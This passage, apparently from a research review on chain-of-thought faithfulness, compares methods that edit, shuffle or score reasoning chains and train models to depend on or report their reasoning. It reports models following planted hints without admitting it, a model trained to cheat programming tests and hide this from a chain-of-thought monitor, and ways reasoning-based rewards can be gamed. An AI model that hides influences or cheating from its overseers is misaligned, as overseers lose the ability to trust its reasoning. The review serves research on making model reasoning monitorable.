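In the tests by Paul and colleagues, GPT-4 was more accurate than ChatGPT on GSM8K, but its indirect effect was much smaller (21.0 against 56.3). When they read its responses, they found that it judged the altered steps to be wrong and went on to write correct ones. On the Green Party question, GPT-4 still answered that members cannot vote in the USA after reading the false chain, while Llama-3-70B accepted the chain and gave the false answer. The paper marks GPT-4's response as a failure and Llama-3-70B's as a success.

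In an example from Akter and colleagues, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The original chain ends "20 - 8 = 12 dollars left", and the edit changes only the operator, so the new chain ends "20 + 8 = 12 dollars left". Given the edited chain, the ordinary model answers 12 and the CSR model answers 28. The researchers take this as evidence that only the CSR model uses its reasoning. However, 12 is both the right answer and the number at the end of the edited chain, so the ordinary model may have relied on the chain too, by copying the number from it. The CSR model recalculated the faulty equation and got a wrong answer, which is more than the 20 dollars Jessie started with.

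In both methods, the answer comes immediately after the altered chain, so the model cannot give the better response of pointing out the mistake first. It can only follow the error or override it without comment, and the loss is lower when it follows the error.

Akter and colleagues address a related worry, that CSR might teach a brittle rule such as "change the answer if any operator changes". They reply that their models tolerate paraphrases and are more sensitive to swaps of multiplication and division (91.2%) than of addition and subtraction (85.7%), which usually change the result less. They add that, in mathematics and logic, the effect of swapping an operator is unambiguous. This shows that the models distinguish edits that matter from edits that don't, but it does not answer the objection about correcting errors, because a model that follows faulty reasoning would pass the same tests.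 The paper even lists, among CSR's failures, cases where a model dismisses an edited chain as nonsense.

Paul and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge that their measure does not assess a model's real internal reasoning, and they attribute GPT-4's low score to its corrections. But they also cite GPT-4's low sensitivity to altered chains as one sign that language models reason inconsistently.

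The objection is weaker when the model corrects an error without saying so. If a chain ends in "20 + 8 = 31" and the model answers 28 without explanation, a reader cannot tell where 28 came from. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* distinguishes these silent corrections from ones the model acknowledges. The researchers took valid chains for school mathematics problems, changed a number, and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue. They read the responses and classed a recovery as faithful if the model identified the error and unfaithful otherwise.

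All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4's extra recoveries were open, and its silent recoveries became rarer. For the other two models, most of the extra recoveries were silent. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes produced more open recoveries in all three and generally fewer silent ones. The paper concludes that different mechanisms produce open and silent recoveries, so training might be able to reduce one without the other, though CSR and FRODO discourage both.

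Silent recovery may also be less common in unedited chains. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for errors that models made themselves and then silently corrected, and found none except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. The additions that Bao and colleagues studied are an exception, but if current models seldom correct their own errors silently, training on planted errors prepares them for a situation that rarely arises.

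Models that think at length before answering should not follow every step of their reasoning. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* how such models explore several paths in a draft before giving a final answer. A step on an abandoned path should have little effect on that answer.

### Separating dependence from gullibility

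A better test would let the model continue after the edit and check whether it follows the error, corrects it openly or recovers silently. Only silent recovery would count against the model. *RFEval*, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, does part of this, but it still fails a model that openly corrects the error and returns to its original solution.

Openly correcting a chain does not show that the model depends on it either, since the model might have settled on 28 at the start and criticise any chain that disagrees. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the goal in a way that avoids the conflict: information that matters for the answer should pass through the chain and not around it. One can test for this by editing a part of the chain that the question leaves open, so that the edit introduces no mistake.

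Suppose the problem is "Tom has 20 stamps and gives some away. Choose how many, and say how many he has left." The model writes "He gives away 5" and would answer 15. If we change the 5 to a 7, the right answer becomes 13. This edit introduces no error for the model to correct, so the model will answer 13 if it takes its answer from the chain, but will wrongly answer 15 if it had already chosen that answer. Combining this edit with a planted error distinguishes a model that ignores its chain from one that uses the chain but corrects errors in it.

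| Model | Choice changed from 5 to 7 | Chain changed to "20 + 8 = 31" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its chain and checks it | 13 | Points out the error, answers 28 |
| Uses its chain and believes it | 13 | 31 |
| Ignores its chain | 15 | 28, without comment |

COS would give the second model the highest score and could not distinguish the first from the third, since both answer 28 after the planted error. The model might also well have written an edited choice itself, which avoids the main weakness that *Thought Branches* found in handwritten edits.

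The same items could serve as training data. The answer that follows from the edited choice is correct, so ordinary SFT could teach the model to use the chain without rewarding false answers. It is uncertain whether the habit would spread to problems with only one valid solution. A model could learn to look up free choices in its chain, because it has no other source for them, but still work out 20 + 8 directly from the question.

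## Can reinforcement learning reward causal dependence directly?

FRODO and CSR train a model to answer after altered chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, the alterations can serve for scoring alone. The model writes its own chains, a program measures how much each answer depends on its chain, and training adds the result to the usual reward:

reward = (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) + weight × dependence score

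The dependence score distinguishes attempts that earn the same outcome reward. Suppose a model attempts the stamps problem four times and correctly answers 28 each time. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, so all four get zero and provide no training signal. If the reward also includes CIR, which measures how far the answer's probability shifts when the chain is cut short, the attempts can differ. If three chains score 0.61 and the fourth scores 0.01, GRPO gives each of the three +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, the same values as if the fourth answer had been wrong. The weight on CIR doesn't affect these values, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Once a model has mastered a task, the dependence score therefore provides almost all of the training signal, and any flaw in it matters a great deal.

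### Expert solutions before reinforcement learning

A reward score can only select among reasoning chains the model already writes. Yu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-3B hardly ever wrote a useful chain on eight of their puzzle tasks, where CIR and SR had fallen close to zero. These tasks include rotating a grid of numbers, counting bits and solving small sudokus. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini explain solutions as if to a student, fine-tuned the model on the explanations without the final answers, and then ran ordinary RLVR. The table gives the approximate final scores.

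| Expert solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Two solutions can teach a model little about sudoku, but they show it what written working looks like, and that was enough to prevent the collapse. With more solutions, accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63, so some of the gain in CIR may come from a better grasp of the tasks. This experiment rewarded only correct answers, so a dependence reward isn't always necessary.

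### Rewarding CIR or SR

The same team then left out the expert solutions and added CIR or SR to the reward. To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points in the chain instead of after every token. Each reward raised its own score and generally the other one too. Plain RLVR learned faster at first, but the final accuracy was the same. Three further runs with CIR confirmed the match in final accuracy. The team could not afford repeat runs for SR, which needs calls to GPT-4o-mini. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model got almost no answers right at the start.

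A model could earn the SR reward by copying out the question. If the chain begins "Tom has 20 stamps and his aunt gives him 8 more", the second model, which has to answer from the chain alone, can work out the answer itself, and the chain scores 1 without containing any reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the chains with a stricter version, SR−, which first deletes any paraphrase of the question. The gains persisted, so copying does not explain them. In principle, a chain could still reveal the answer by writing it as "twenty-eight", because SR deletes only exact matches.

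CIR has a different weakness. It rewards any late rise in the answer's probability. A four-token chain that raises the probability of 28 from 0.05 to 0.99 only at its last token scores 0.61, but it would score 0.77 if sixteen tokens of irrelevant text came first. A chain could also raise its score by starting with a wrong guess and correcting it in the last line. This is harder when the model can add 20 and 8 without writing anything, but the wrong guess might still mislead it until the correction.

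*Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the moment from which the model would answer correctly if stopped and told to answer. The paper separates this timing from whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation. CIR mostly measures the timing. In Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, CIR had a correlation of 0.7 with chain length. Such a correlation would appear whether the extra steps only delayed the answer or helped the model reach it. One could distinguish these cases by deleting the early part of the chain. If the model still reaches its answer with the same confidence, that part only delayed it.

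### Shuffling the steps

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual edits to a reasoning chain don't separate dependence on the reasoning from loss of information. Cutting a chain removes facts and results along with the reasoning, and planting an error adds a false statement, so the answer may change for either of those reasons. A model can also maximise a reward based on cutting without reasoning usefully. If it writes a nearly empty chain and then guesses, it will probably guess differently each time the program cuts the chain, so a lucky guess earns the full reward for dependence.

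Their alternative keeps every line of the chain but changes the order. Suppose Tom starts with 20 stamps, gets 8, gives away half and buys 3, and the model writes:

1. Tom starts with 20.
2. 20 + 8 = 28.
3. 28 ÷ 2 = 14.
4. 14 + 3 = 17.

The program draws two random orders, such as 4, 1, 3, 2, and rejects any that stay too close to the original. A frozen copy of the model from before training then rates the final answer:

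score = L(original order) − average L(shuffled orders)

L is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. If the answer 17 has a probability of 0.9 after the original chain and 0.5 and 0.3 after the two shuffled ones, the score is −0.11 + 0.95 = 0.84.

These scores are not comparable between questions, so the program ranks the right answers to each question by score:

bonus = 0.3 × [2 × (rank − 1) / (number of right answers − 1) − 1]

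With three right answers, the bonuses are −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Wrong answers get no bonus, and every well-formatted response gets a further 0.2. With the small weight of 0.3, even the lowest-ranked right answer scores well above a wrong one. With a weight of 1, the two would score the same.

Shuffling still changes one kind of information, the answer's position. In the order above, the last line is "20 + 8 = 28", so a model that merely copies the last number would switch from 17 to 28, and the chain would get a high score.

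The team's check does not settle this. They inserted a sentence that reveals the answer at different places in the chain and found that the shuffling score varied only from 0.07 to 0.12, while the score based on planted mistakes varied from 0.36 to 0.54 and the score based on cutting from 0.25 to 0.68. But the scores differ in scale, and the shuffling score varied slightly more in proportion to its size than the mistake score. Shuffling also moves the inserted sentence to a random place, so its original position could hardly affect the score.

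### What shuffling misses

The steps in some good reasoning can come in any order. If a shopper works out the cost of the apples, then the pears, then the plums, and adds them up, the total depends on all three costs, but shuffling those lines would barely affect it. The same is true of a list of evidence for and against a diagnosis, or of separate cases in a proof. For such chains, we can infer little from a low score about whether the answer depends on the steps.

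Ranking makes this worse because, even if all the right answers to a question come from chains of this kind and their scores differ only by chance, the highest-scoring chain still gets +0.3 and the lowest-scoring gets −0.3. Over many questions, training could favour chains whose steps depend on each other unnecessarily. The method also leaves out chains of fewer than four lines, which include most sensible answers to the original stamps problem.

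The model in training cannot raise its score by developing a private code, because the frozen scorer could not decode it. But the score then measures how much the frozen copy needs the chain, not how much the trained model does. The trained model could work out 17 directly from the question and still score well by writing an orderly chain that the frozen copy can use.

### Comparing the rewards

*CRoS* trains Gemma-3-4B on puzzles about family and social relations and on number-grid puzzles. It compares seven models: the original, one rewarded only for right answers, and five with an added reward for dependence. Two of those five rewards use Lanham and colleagues' tests, which cut the chain of thought short or insert mistakes into it.

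For the third column of the table, they added hints that pointed to a wrong answer and counted how often a model that followed the hint acknowledged this in its chain. The last column is the sycophancy rate, averaged over the same four hint types.

| Added reward | Accuracy on five unseen tasks | Tokens per chain | Acknowledged the hint | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% | 10.6% |
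| None | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Cutting | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Planted mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| SR | 43.8% | not given | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Shuffling | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% | 21.8% |

The chains trained on CIR became very short instead of stalling, and only 30% explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for shuffling. The reward for planted mistakes reduced self-correction from 18% to 12% of chains, as one would expect if following errors leads to more reward.

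Differences between the tests may explain why Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that CIR led to more concrete steps without reducing accuracy. In *CRoS*, CIR lowered accuracy by only two points on new puzzles of the kinds used in training (32.5% against 34.5%), and the large loss appeared on other tasks. Yu and colleagues also used tasks on which outcome rewards had already reduced the chains to almost nothing, so CIR could barely shorten them further. The choice of training puzzles matters too, since CIR beat the outcome reward on unseen tasks, 43.4% to 39.2%, when the *CRoS* team trained on number grids alone.

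Shuffling's lead in accuracy over the outcome reward is smaller than the table suggests. The table's 5.0-point lead was measured on 100 problems per task. With 500 per task, the lead was 1.3 points at the same difficulty and averaged 1.7 points over five levels of difficulty. The lead also depends on ranking the scores. With the raw score as the reward and a weight of 1, shuffling did worse than no added reward. CIR also improved with ranking but still fell short of the outcome reward.

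The hint result is stronger evidence because hints played no part in training. Under a stricter count, which required the chain to name the source of the hint, the rates were 26.0% for shuffling and 13.3% for the outcome reward. But the model trained on shuffling also followed hints more often. If the sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which a model followed the hint, multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how often it did so without admitting it, which is 14% of questions for shuffling and 11% for the outcome reward. On this estimate, shuffling leads to more hidden influence than the outcome reward does, even though the model trained on shuffling admits a larger share of the influence.

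The model also declined fewer unanswerable questions. On one set, it refused 4.0%, compared with 7.6% after training with the outcome reward and 11.3% before training. The team suggests that both changes may be inherent in rewarding dependence, because a model that relies more on its chain will also carry bad ideas from the chain into its answer.

### Influence measured inside the network

In *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use derivatives instead of editing the chain. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and their method, Causally-Enhanced Policy Optimization (CE-PO), computes how much a tiny change in those numbers would alter the probability of later text. It does this for three links: question to chain, chain to answer, and question directly to answer.

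Used as a reward on their own, the raw derivatives invited gaming. Chains from Qwen3-4B grew until they reached the 2,048-token limit. Wang and colleagues therefore shuffle the words of the earlier text, compute the derivatives again, and remove the patterns that survive, since these cannot reflect its meaning. This stopped the growth. A power mean then combines the three links with a score for the answer, a:

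reward = (0.7a^p + 0.1s₁^p + 0.1s₂^p + 0.1s₃^p)^(1/p), with p = 0.2

A low p makes the reward more sensitive to a weak link. When a is 0.9 and all three links are 0.5, the reward is 0.76. If one link drops to 0.01, the reward falls to 0.59, whereas an ordinary weighted average would fall only from 0.78 to 0.73.

The table compares average accuracy (%) on four sets of questions, covering mathematics, formal causal inference, law and logic.

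| Model | Untrained | GRPO, answer score only | GRPO with CE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.3 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.2 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.2 | 31.2 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.6 | 43.8 | 49.4 |

The baseline is weak because its answer score, BERTScore, measures how similar an answer's wording is to the reference, whereas RLVR checks whether the answer is right. When the researchers replaced BERTScore with a right-or-wrong score from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B trained with CE-PO reached only 43.0%, no better than the untrained model. So the table does not show that CE-PO would improve on RLVR.

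It is also doubtful that the reward favours the intended graph, Z → X → Y, because one of the reward's three links runs directly from question to answer, and that graph has no such link. Removing this link from the reward lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 27.8%, and removing either of the others lowered it almost as much. Each link's score is also the share of its influence that lies in its single strongest pattern, so a weak influence with one pattern scores 1, while a strong one spread evenly over two patterns scores 0.5. A higher score therefore need not mean that the answer depends more on the reasoning chain. The experiments measured judged accuracy and did not edit any chains to test this dependence.

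### A reward for steps that matter

Basu and Chakraborty turned their deletion test into a reward. Their method drops a random step from the chain, rewards the model if the answer changes and penalises it if it doesn't. A second version, LC-CoSR, also requires dropping a step to shift the answer probabilities by a minimum amount.

In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 problems from GSM8K, the average reward was −0.129 for LC-CoSR, −0.141 without the minimum and −0.343 for GRPO. They take the difference as proof that training can increase dependence on individual steps, but they also describe this reward as a measure of task performance, and it cannot measure both. They say they have not yet measured that dependence after training.

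The one relevant figure they give is evidence of the opposite. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.0000035 during training, so dropping a step left the answer probabilities practically unchanged. The minimum they set for this divergence could not have any effect, because it was −0.05 and the divergence is never negative.

The deletion test may also count failed replies as dependence. Basu and Chakraborty had o4-mini label film reviews as positive or negative, then showed it each review again with only one sentence of its reasoning. It repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, though guessing would have matched it about half the time. Most of these replies were probably blank or unreadable. If so, such replies may also explain many of the changes they counted after deleting a step from o4-mini's reasoning. Rewarding any change in the answer would encourage these failures.

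### Guarding against gaming

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) pays more attention to this risk. Its reward compares the model's attempts at the same prompt. It divides the probability of an output after its own chain by the average probability of that output after all the attempts' chains, then takes the logarithm and adjusts for length. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The ratio is then 3, and the reward before the length adjustment is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If every chain leads to 28, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, so the method provides little training signal on easy sums.

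A model could exploit this reward by learning a code, such as a greeting in the chain that always precedes a certain output. To discourage this, the researchers limit how far the outputs that follow a given chain may drift from those of the original model. They also cap the reward within each group of attempts, so the most informative chains all earn the same reward and training concentrates on differences among the rest. An earlier paper on the same kind of reward, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), capped it at a fixed level.

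In one experiment, the researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor reading its chains of thought. The monitor, which took no part in the new training, caught 1.4% of the cheating before it and 37.4% after, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% but raised false alarms in 20.1% of honest cases. When the researchers instead rewarded longer chains, matching the same average length, the monitor caught only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to be brief, which lowered the quality of its chains as judged by another model. The method recovered 56% of the lost quality and kept 80% of the savings in length.

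| Reward | Guard against gaming | Result on a measure not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| CIR | None specific to delay | SR rose, but models acknowledged fewer hints |
| SR | SR− as a check | CIR rose, but models acknowledged fewer hints |
| Shuffling | Frozen scorer, ranking of right answers | Models acknowledged more hints but also followed more |
| CE-PO | Removal of patterns that survive shuffling | Judged accuracy rose, dependence untested |
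| LC-CoSR | A minimum that cannot take effect | None reported |
| Comparison of attempts | Limit on drift, control for length | A monitor caught more cheating |

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps the reward unchanged and instead changes how the model learns from it. In one version, the model cannot read the prompt directly at the answer step while each training update is computed, so the update has to strengthen the route through the chain. In another, the model can still read the prompt at that step, but training cannot reinforce the direct connection. Neither version has a dependence score that the model could game. However, the model can still read the prompt when it answers in normal use, so a shortcut it learned before this training may survive.

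## Can a model be trained to write reasoning that predicts its counterfactual behaviour?

A dependence reward goes up when an answer would change along with its chain of thought. But people who read the chain often want to know what the model would have answered if the prompt had been slightly different. Suppose the user guesses 27 in the stamps problem and the model answers 27. If its chain reads "20 + 8 = 28, but the user thinks it's 27, so I'll go with 27", a reader can predict that the model would have answered 28 without the guess. If the chain reads "20 and 8 make 27", the reader will wrongly predict 27 again. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation makes such predictions more accurate.

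*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes how to measure this. A predictor, usually another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed one. It then predicts again with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the errors that the explanation could have prevented:

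simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.33, because it removes a third of the errors. All 18 models tested had a positive gain, and the highest gains were about a third. So even without training, explanations carry some information about what a model would do, but most of the errors remain.

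### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use these predictions to choose training data. Their method, CST, has five steps:

1. A program adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion or a comment that marks one option as correct. The same question without the cue is the counterfactual.
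2. The model answers both versions, writing a chain of thought each time.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the cued question with the model's chain and answer, and predicts the answer to the uncued question. If it is right, the chain counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the chain.
4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites the chains that led to wrong predictions. Where the cue changed the answer, the new chain first argues for the uncued answer and then states that the model is switching because of the cue. The copy gets ten attempts to produce a chain from which the simulator predicts correctly.
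5. The model trains on the good chains and against the bad ones, and the process starts again, for up to six rounds.

The loss for one question is

loss = −R log p(good chain and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad chain and answer) + ε)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the text, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R is 5 if the chain made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, and smaller otherwise.

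As written, the loss term for bad chains can have almost no effect. A chain of 150 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00000014, so the second logarithm is almost zero. The term would matter if the researchers applied the penalty token by token, but the formula doesn't show that. They found little difference between factors of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Their full scheme beat training on good chains alone with equal weights, but that comparison removed both the weighting and the bad chains, so the improvement may come from the weighting.

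### Results with planted cues

Most experiments used 1,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, with five runs each. The models were gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Six cues appeared in training, and six others, including a ouija board and a desperate user about to lose a job, appeared only in tests.

The training cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would therefore be right 65% of the time without detecting anything. To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts use the G-mean:

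G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers for which it correctly predicts no change. With a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the G-mean is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. The simulator that always predicts "no change" has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0.

On MMLU, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 35 points (the abstract calls these accuracy points). The gains ranged from 31 to 48 points on four other question sets covering inference, ethics and law. On SNLI's sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not learned to attribute its answer to the cue every time. Predictions made without the chain hardly improved, so the gain came from what the chains contained.

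The effect also carried over to new questions. This table gives the G-mean of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU.

| Test questions | Before CST | After CST |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51% | 79% |
| ARC (school science) | 55% | 90% |
| ETHICS (everyday moral dilemmas) | 36% | 64% |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 25% | 72% |

Asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective than CST. The best of four prompts for Qwen3-235B described the simulation test in detail, but its G-mean was still 25 points below CST's. Model size alone didn't help. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-4B both scored 35% on unfamiliar cues before training, and 70% and 61% respectively after it.

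Rewriting chains was about five times as fast as reinforcement learning alone. It raised the G-mean to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question needed more than ten. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it at 133. The comparison is generous to reinforcement learning, because Hase and Potts gave it the simulator that suited it best. But the comparison covers only planted cues, for which nearly every rewrite succeeds.

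One weakness of the main experiments is that the same simulator selects the training chains and scores the test chains, so some of the gain could come from phrasing that suits that simulator. This is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because a person could also make the right prediction from the printed examples. In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last doughnut and thinks this was acceptable. In its reasoning, the trained model first writes that eating it was wrong, then that it will adjust its response to her perspective.

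### Cues against an answer

CST largely failed with dissuading cues, which argue against an option, for example through a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. The researchers trained on the same four dissuading cues that they tested, although the abstract describes the result as a failure to generalise to dissuading cues. The model fitted its training questions perfectly but did not apply what it had learned to new questions.

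They point to language models' known difficulties with negation. The result is still odd, because every question had only two options, so a cue against A gives the same information as a cue for B. It suggests the model learned something closer to "mention the answer the prompt recommends" than to a general rule for reporting influences.

### Ordinary changes to a question

Hase and Potts also trained models on pairs without planted cues. A language model wrote a related question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most, and they kept only pairs where the simulator predicted the model's answer poorly. Here CST improved predictions by only about 2 points.

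Even that overstates the effect on the chains. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved as much without the chain as with it, because the model's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the advantage of seeing the chain grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. On MMLU, predictions became slightly worse. Training on planted cues did not help with these questions, and training on these questions did not help with planted cues.

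A further experiment may explain the difference. The researchers put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original one, so the model had to anticipate in its chain of thought how an absent cue would affect the answer. It ended up guessing which cue to discuss. A visible cue is an obvious thing to mention, but an ordinary question could change in more ways than a chain of reasonable length can cover.

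Training is easier if the model is told which edit to the prompt to consider. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an investigator model find odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and then run 5 to 15 edited prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model kept misreading the range of a random-number function because the function's parameters had misleading names. They then trained each of two Qwen models to judge whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. Both improved at this in settings they had not been trained on, including questions with planted hints.

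Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. In an appendix to *Would this change your answer?*, these explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. A simulatability score therefore depends on the simulator, and a chain of thought that helps a weak simulator may be useless or misleading to a strong one.

Results from planted cues may also matter less for newer models. Mayne and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such cues reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model no longer follows a cue, its reasoning has no influence from that cue to mention. It is still harder to get the model's reasoning to show what influences its answers to ordinary questions.

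### Two forerunners

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on answers written to match explanations. Suppose a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can. GPT-4 wrote a follow-up question, such as whether penguins can fly, and Claude 2 gave the answer implied by the explanation, which is that they can. Llama 2 13B was then trained on these examples with supervised fine-tuning. The share of its follow-up answers that matched what a reader would expect from its explanations rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

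As in the penguin example, this method can make a model consistent by changing its answers. In one example in the paper, the model's explanation gave the same two release dates for a pair of films before and after training, but consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model answered the follow-up questions differently.

Verbalisation fine-tuning is closer to CST. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for MMLU questions on which a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. They had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the chain Llama had written without the cue to acknowledge the cue's influence and end in the cued answer. They then fine-tuned Llama on the edited chains.

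Hase and Potts compared CST with verbalisation fine-tuning on MMLU, using gpt-oss-120b. CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. Both methods rewrite chains, but verbalisation fine-tuning selects them using a judge that checks whether the chain admits to using the cue, while CST checks whether the simulator can predict the uncued answer. The G-mean is also based on the simulator's predictions, so the comparison favours CST, which trains on them. Hase and Potts also ran both methods themselves, and they tested verbalisation fine-tuning on its own, although Turpin and colleagues designed it as preparation for reinforcement learning.

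### Reporting a cause or removing it

Unlike CST, invariance penalties aim to stop a model from following cues. In the stamps problem, the two methods lead to different results when the user guesses 27.

| Model | Answer with the guess | Answer without it | Chain with the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27 | 28 | "20 and 8 make 27" |
| Trained to report the guess | 27 | 28 | "I get 28, but I'll go with your 27" |
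| Trained to ignore the guess | 28 | 28 | "20 + 8 = 28" |

A reader can predict what either trained model would answer without the guess, but only the model that ignores the guess gets the sum right. The model that reports the guess's influence still has an arrow from guess to answer in its causal graph.

CST trains the model to keep following the cue. A rewritten chain has to end in the model's original answer, so if the cue produced that answer, the model learns to give it again. Four out of five cues pointed to a wrong option. The examples with the highest weight are mostly ones where the cue produced the answer, because the simulator rarely predicts a cue's influence unless the chain mentions it. The training data also include many of the model's uncued answers, to keep those answers stable.

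With the weight set to 5, cue influence stayed roughly constant in the larger models. But Hase and Potts chose this value partly for that reason, so the result does not show that honest reporting leaves behaviour unchanged. Higher weights can make the model follow cues more often, while lower weights can both reduce cue influence and improve the simulator's predictions.

Turpin and colleagues compared the aims directly. One copy of Llama learned to admit the influence of two cues. Another learned to ignore them, by imitating the chains it had written without them. The researchers then trained both copies, and an unprepared one, with a faulty reward that paid for the cued wrong answer whenever a cue was present. An undetected case is an answer that follows the cue without admitting it:

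undetected = (1 − share of influenced answers that admit the cue) × share of answers influenced

The table gives results for five cues before and after the copies were trained on the faulty reward. The copies had not encountered these cues before that training.

| Preparation | Influenced by the cue | Admitted it when influenced | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% → over 99% | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
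| Learning to admit cues | slightly over 10% → over 99% | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 2.5% → over 99% | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |

Learning to ignore cues gave better results before training with the faulty reward but the worst results afterwards, because that training made the cues influence the model again and it had not learned to mention them. Removing an influence is therefore better when later training won't reward it, but teaching the model to report the influence is more robust when later training might.

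The 94% needs qualification because the cue determined nearly every answer by the end of training, so a model that always blamed the cue would nearly always have been right. This copy came close to doing this, and its ability to distinguish influenced from uninfluenced answers had fallen from a peak of 77% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. In a separate run, the researchers left three cues out of the faulty reward. On those cues, undetected cases made up 15% of answers, compared with 63% for the unprepared copy.

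In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B writes a rule for how it handles a type of request, and separately responds to a request of that type. A jury of language models scores how well the rule and the response agree. The developer can then choose whether training adjusts the rules, the responses or both.

Adjusting the rules raised the simulatability gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Adjusting the responses reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the gain fell to −0.29, meaning the stated rules made predictions worse than no rules did. Adjusting both gave a gain of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5%. Agreement alone was also easy to achieve with uninformative rules. The model often settled on the rule "be safe" for everything, and the researchers had to constrain the format and add other rewards to prevent this.

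### Must an accurate report cause the answer?

An explanation written after an answer cannot have caused it, but it can still be accurate. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, call this explanatory faithfulness, and use causal faithfulness for when the answer depends on the explanation. They insert a word or a biased hint into a question and record whether the model's decision changes. In their example, a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report seems helpful, but inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" suggests he may want the credit. The model then explains its decision and is rewarded for mentioning the inserted text if it changed the decision, or for leaving it out if it didn't.

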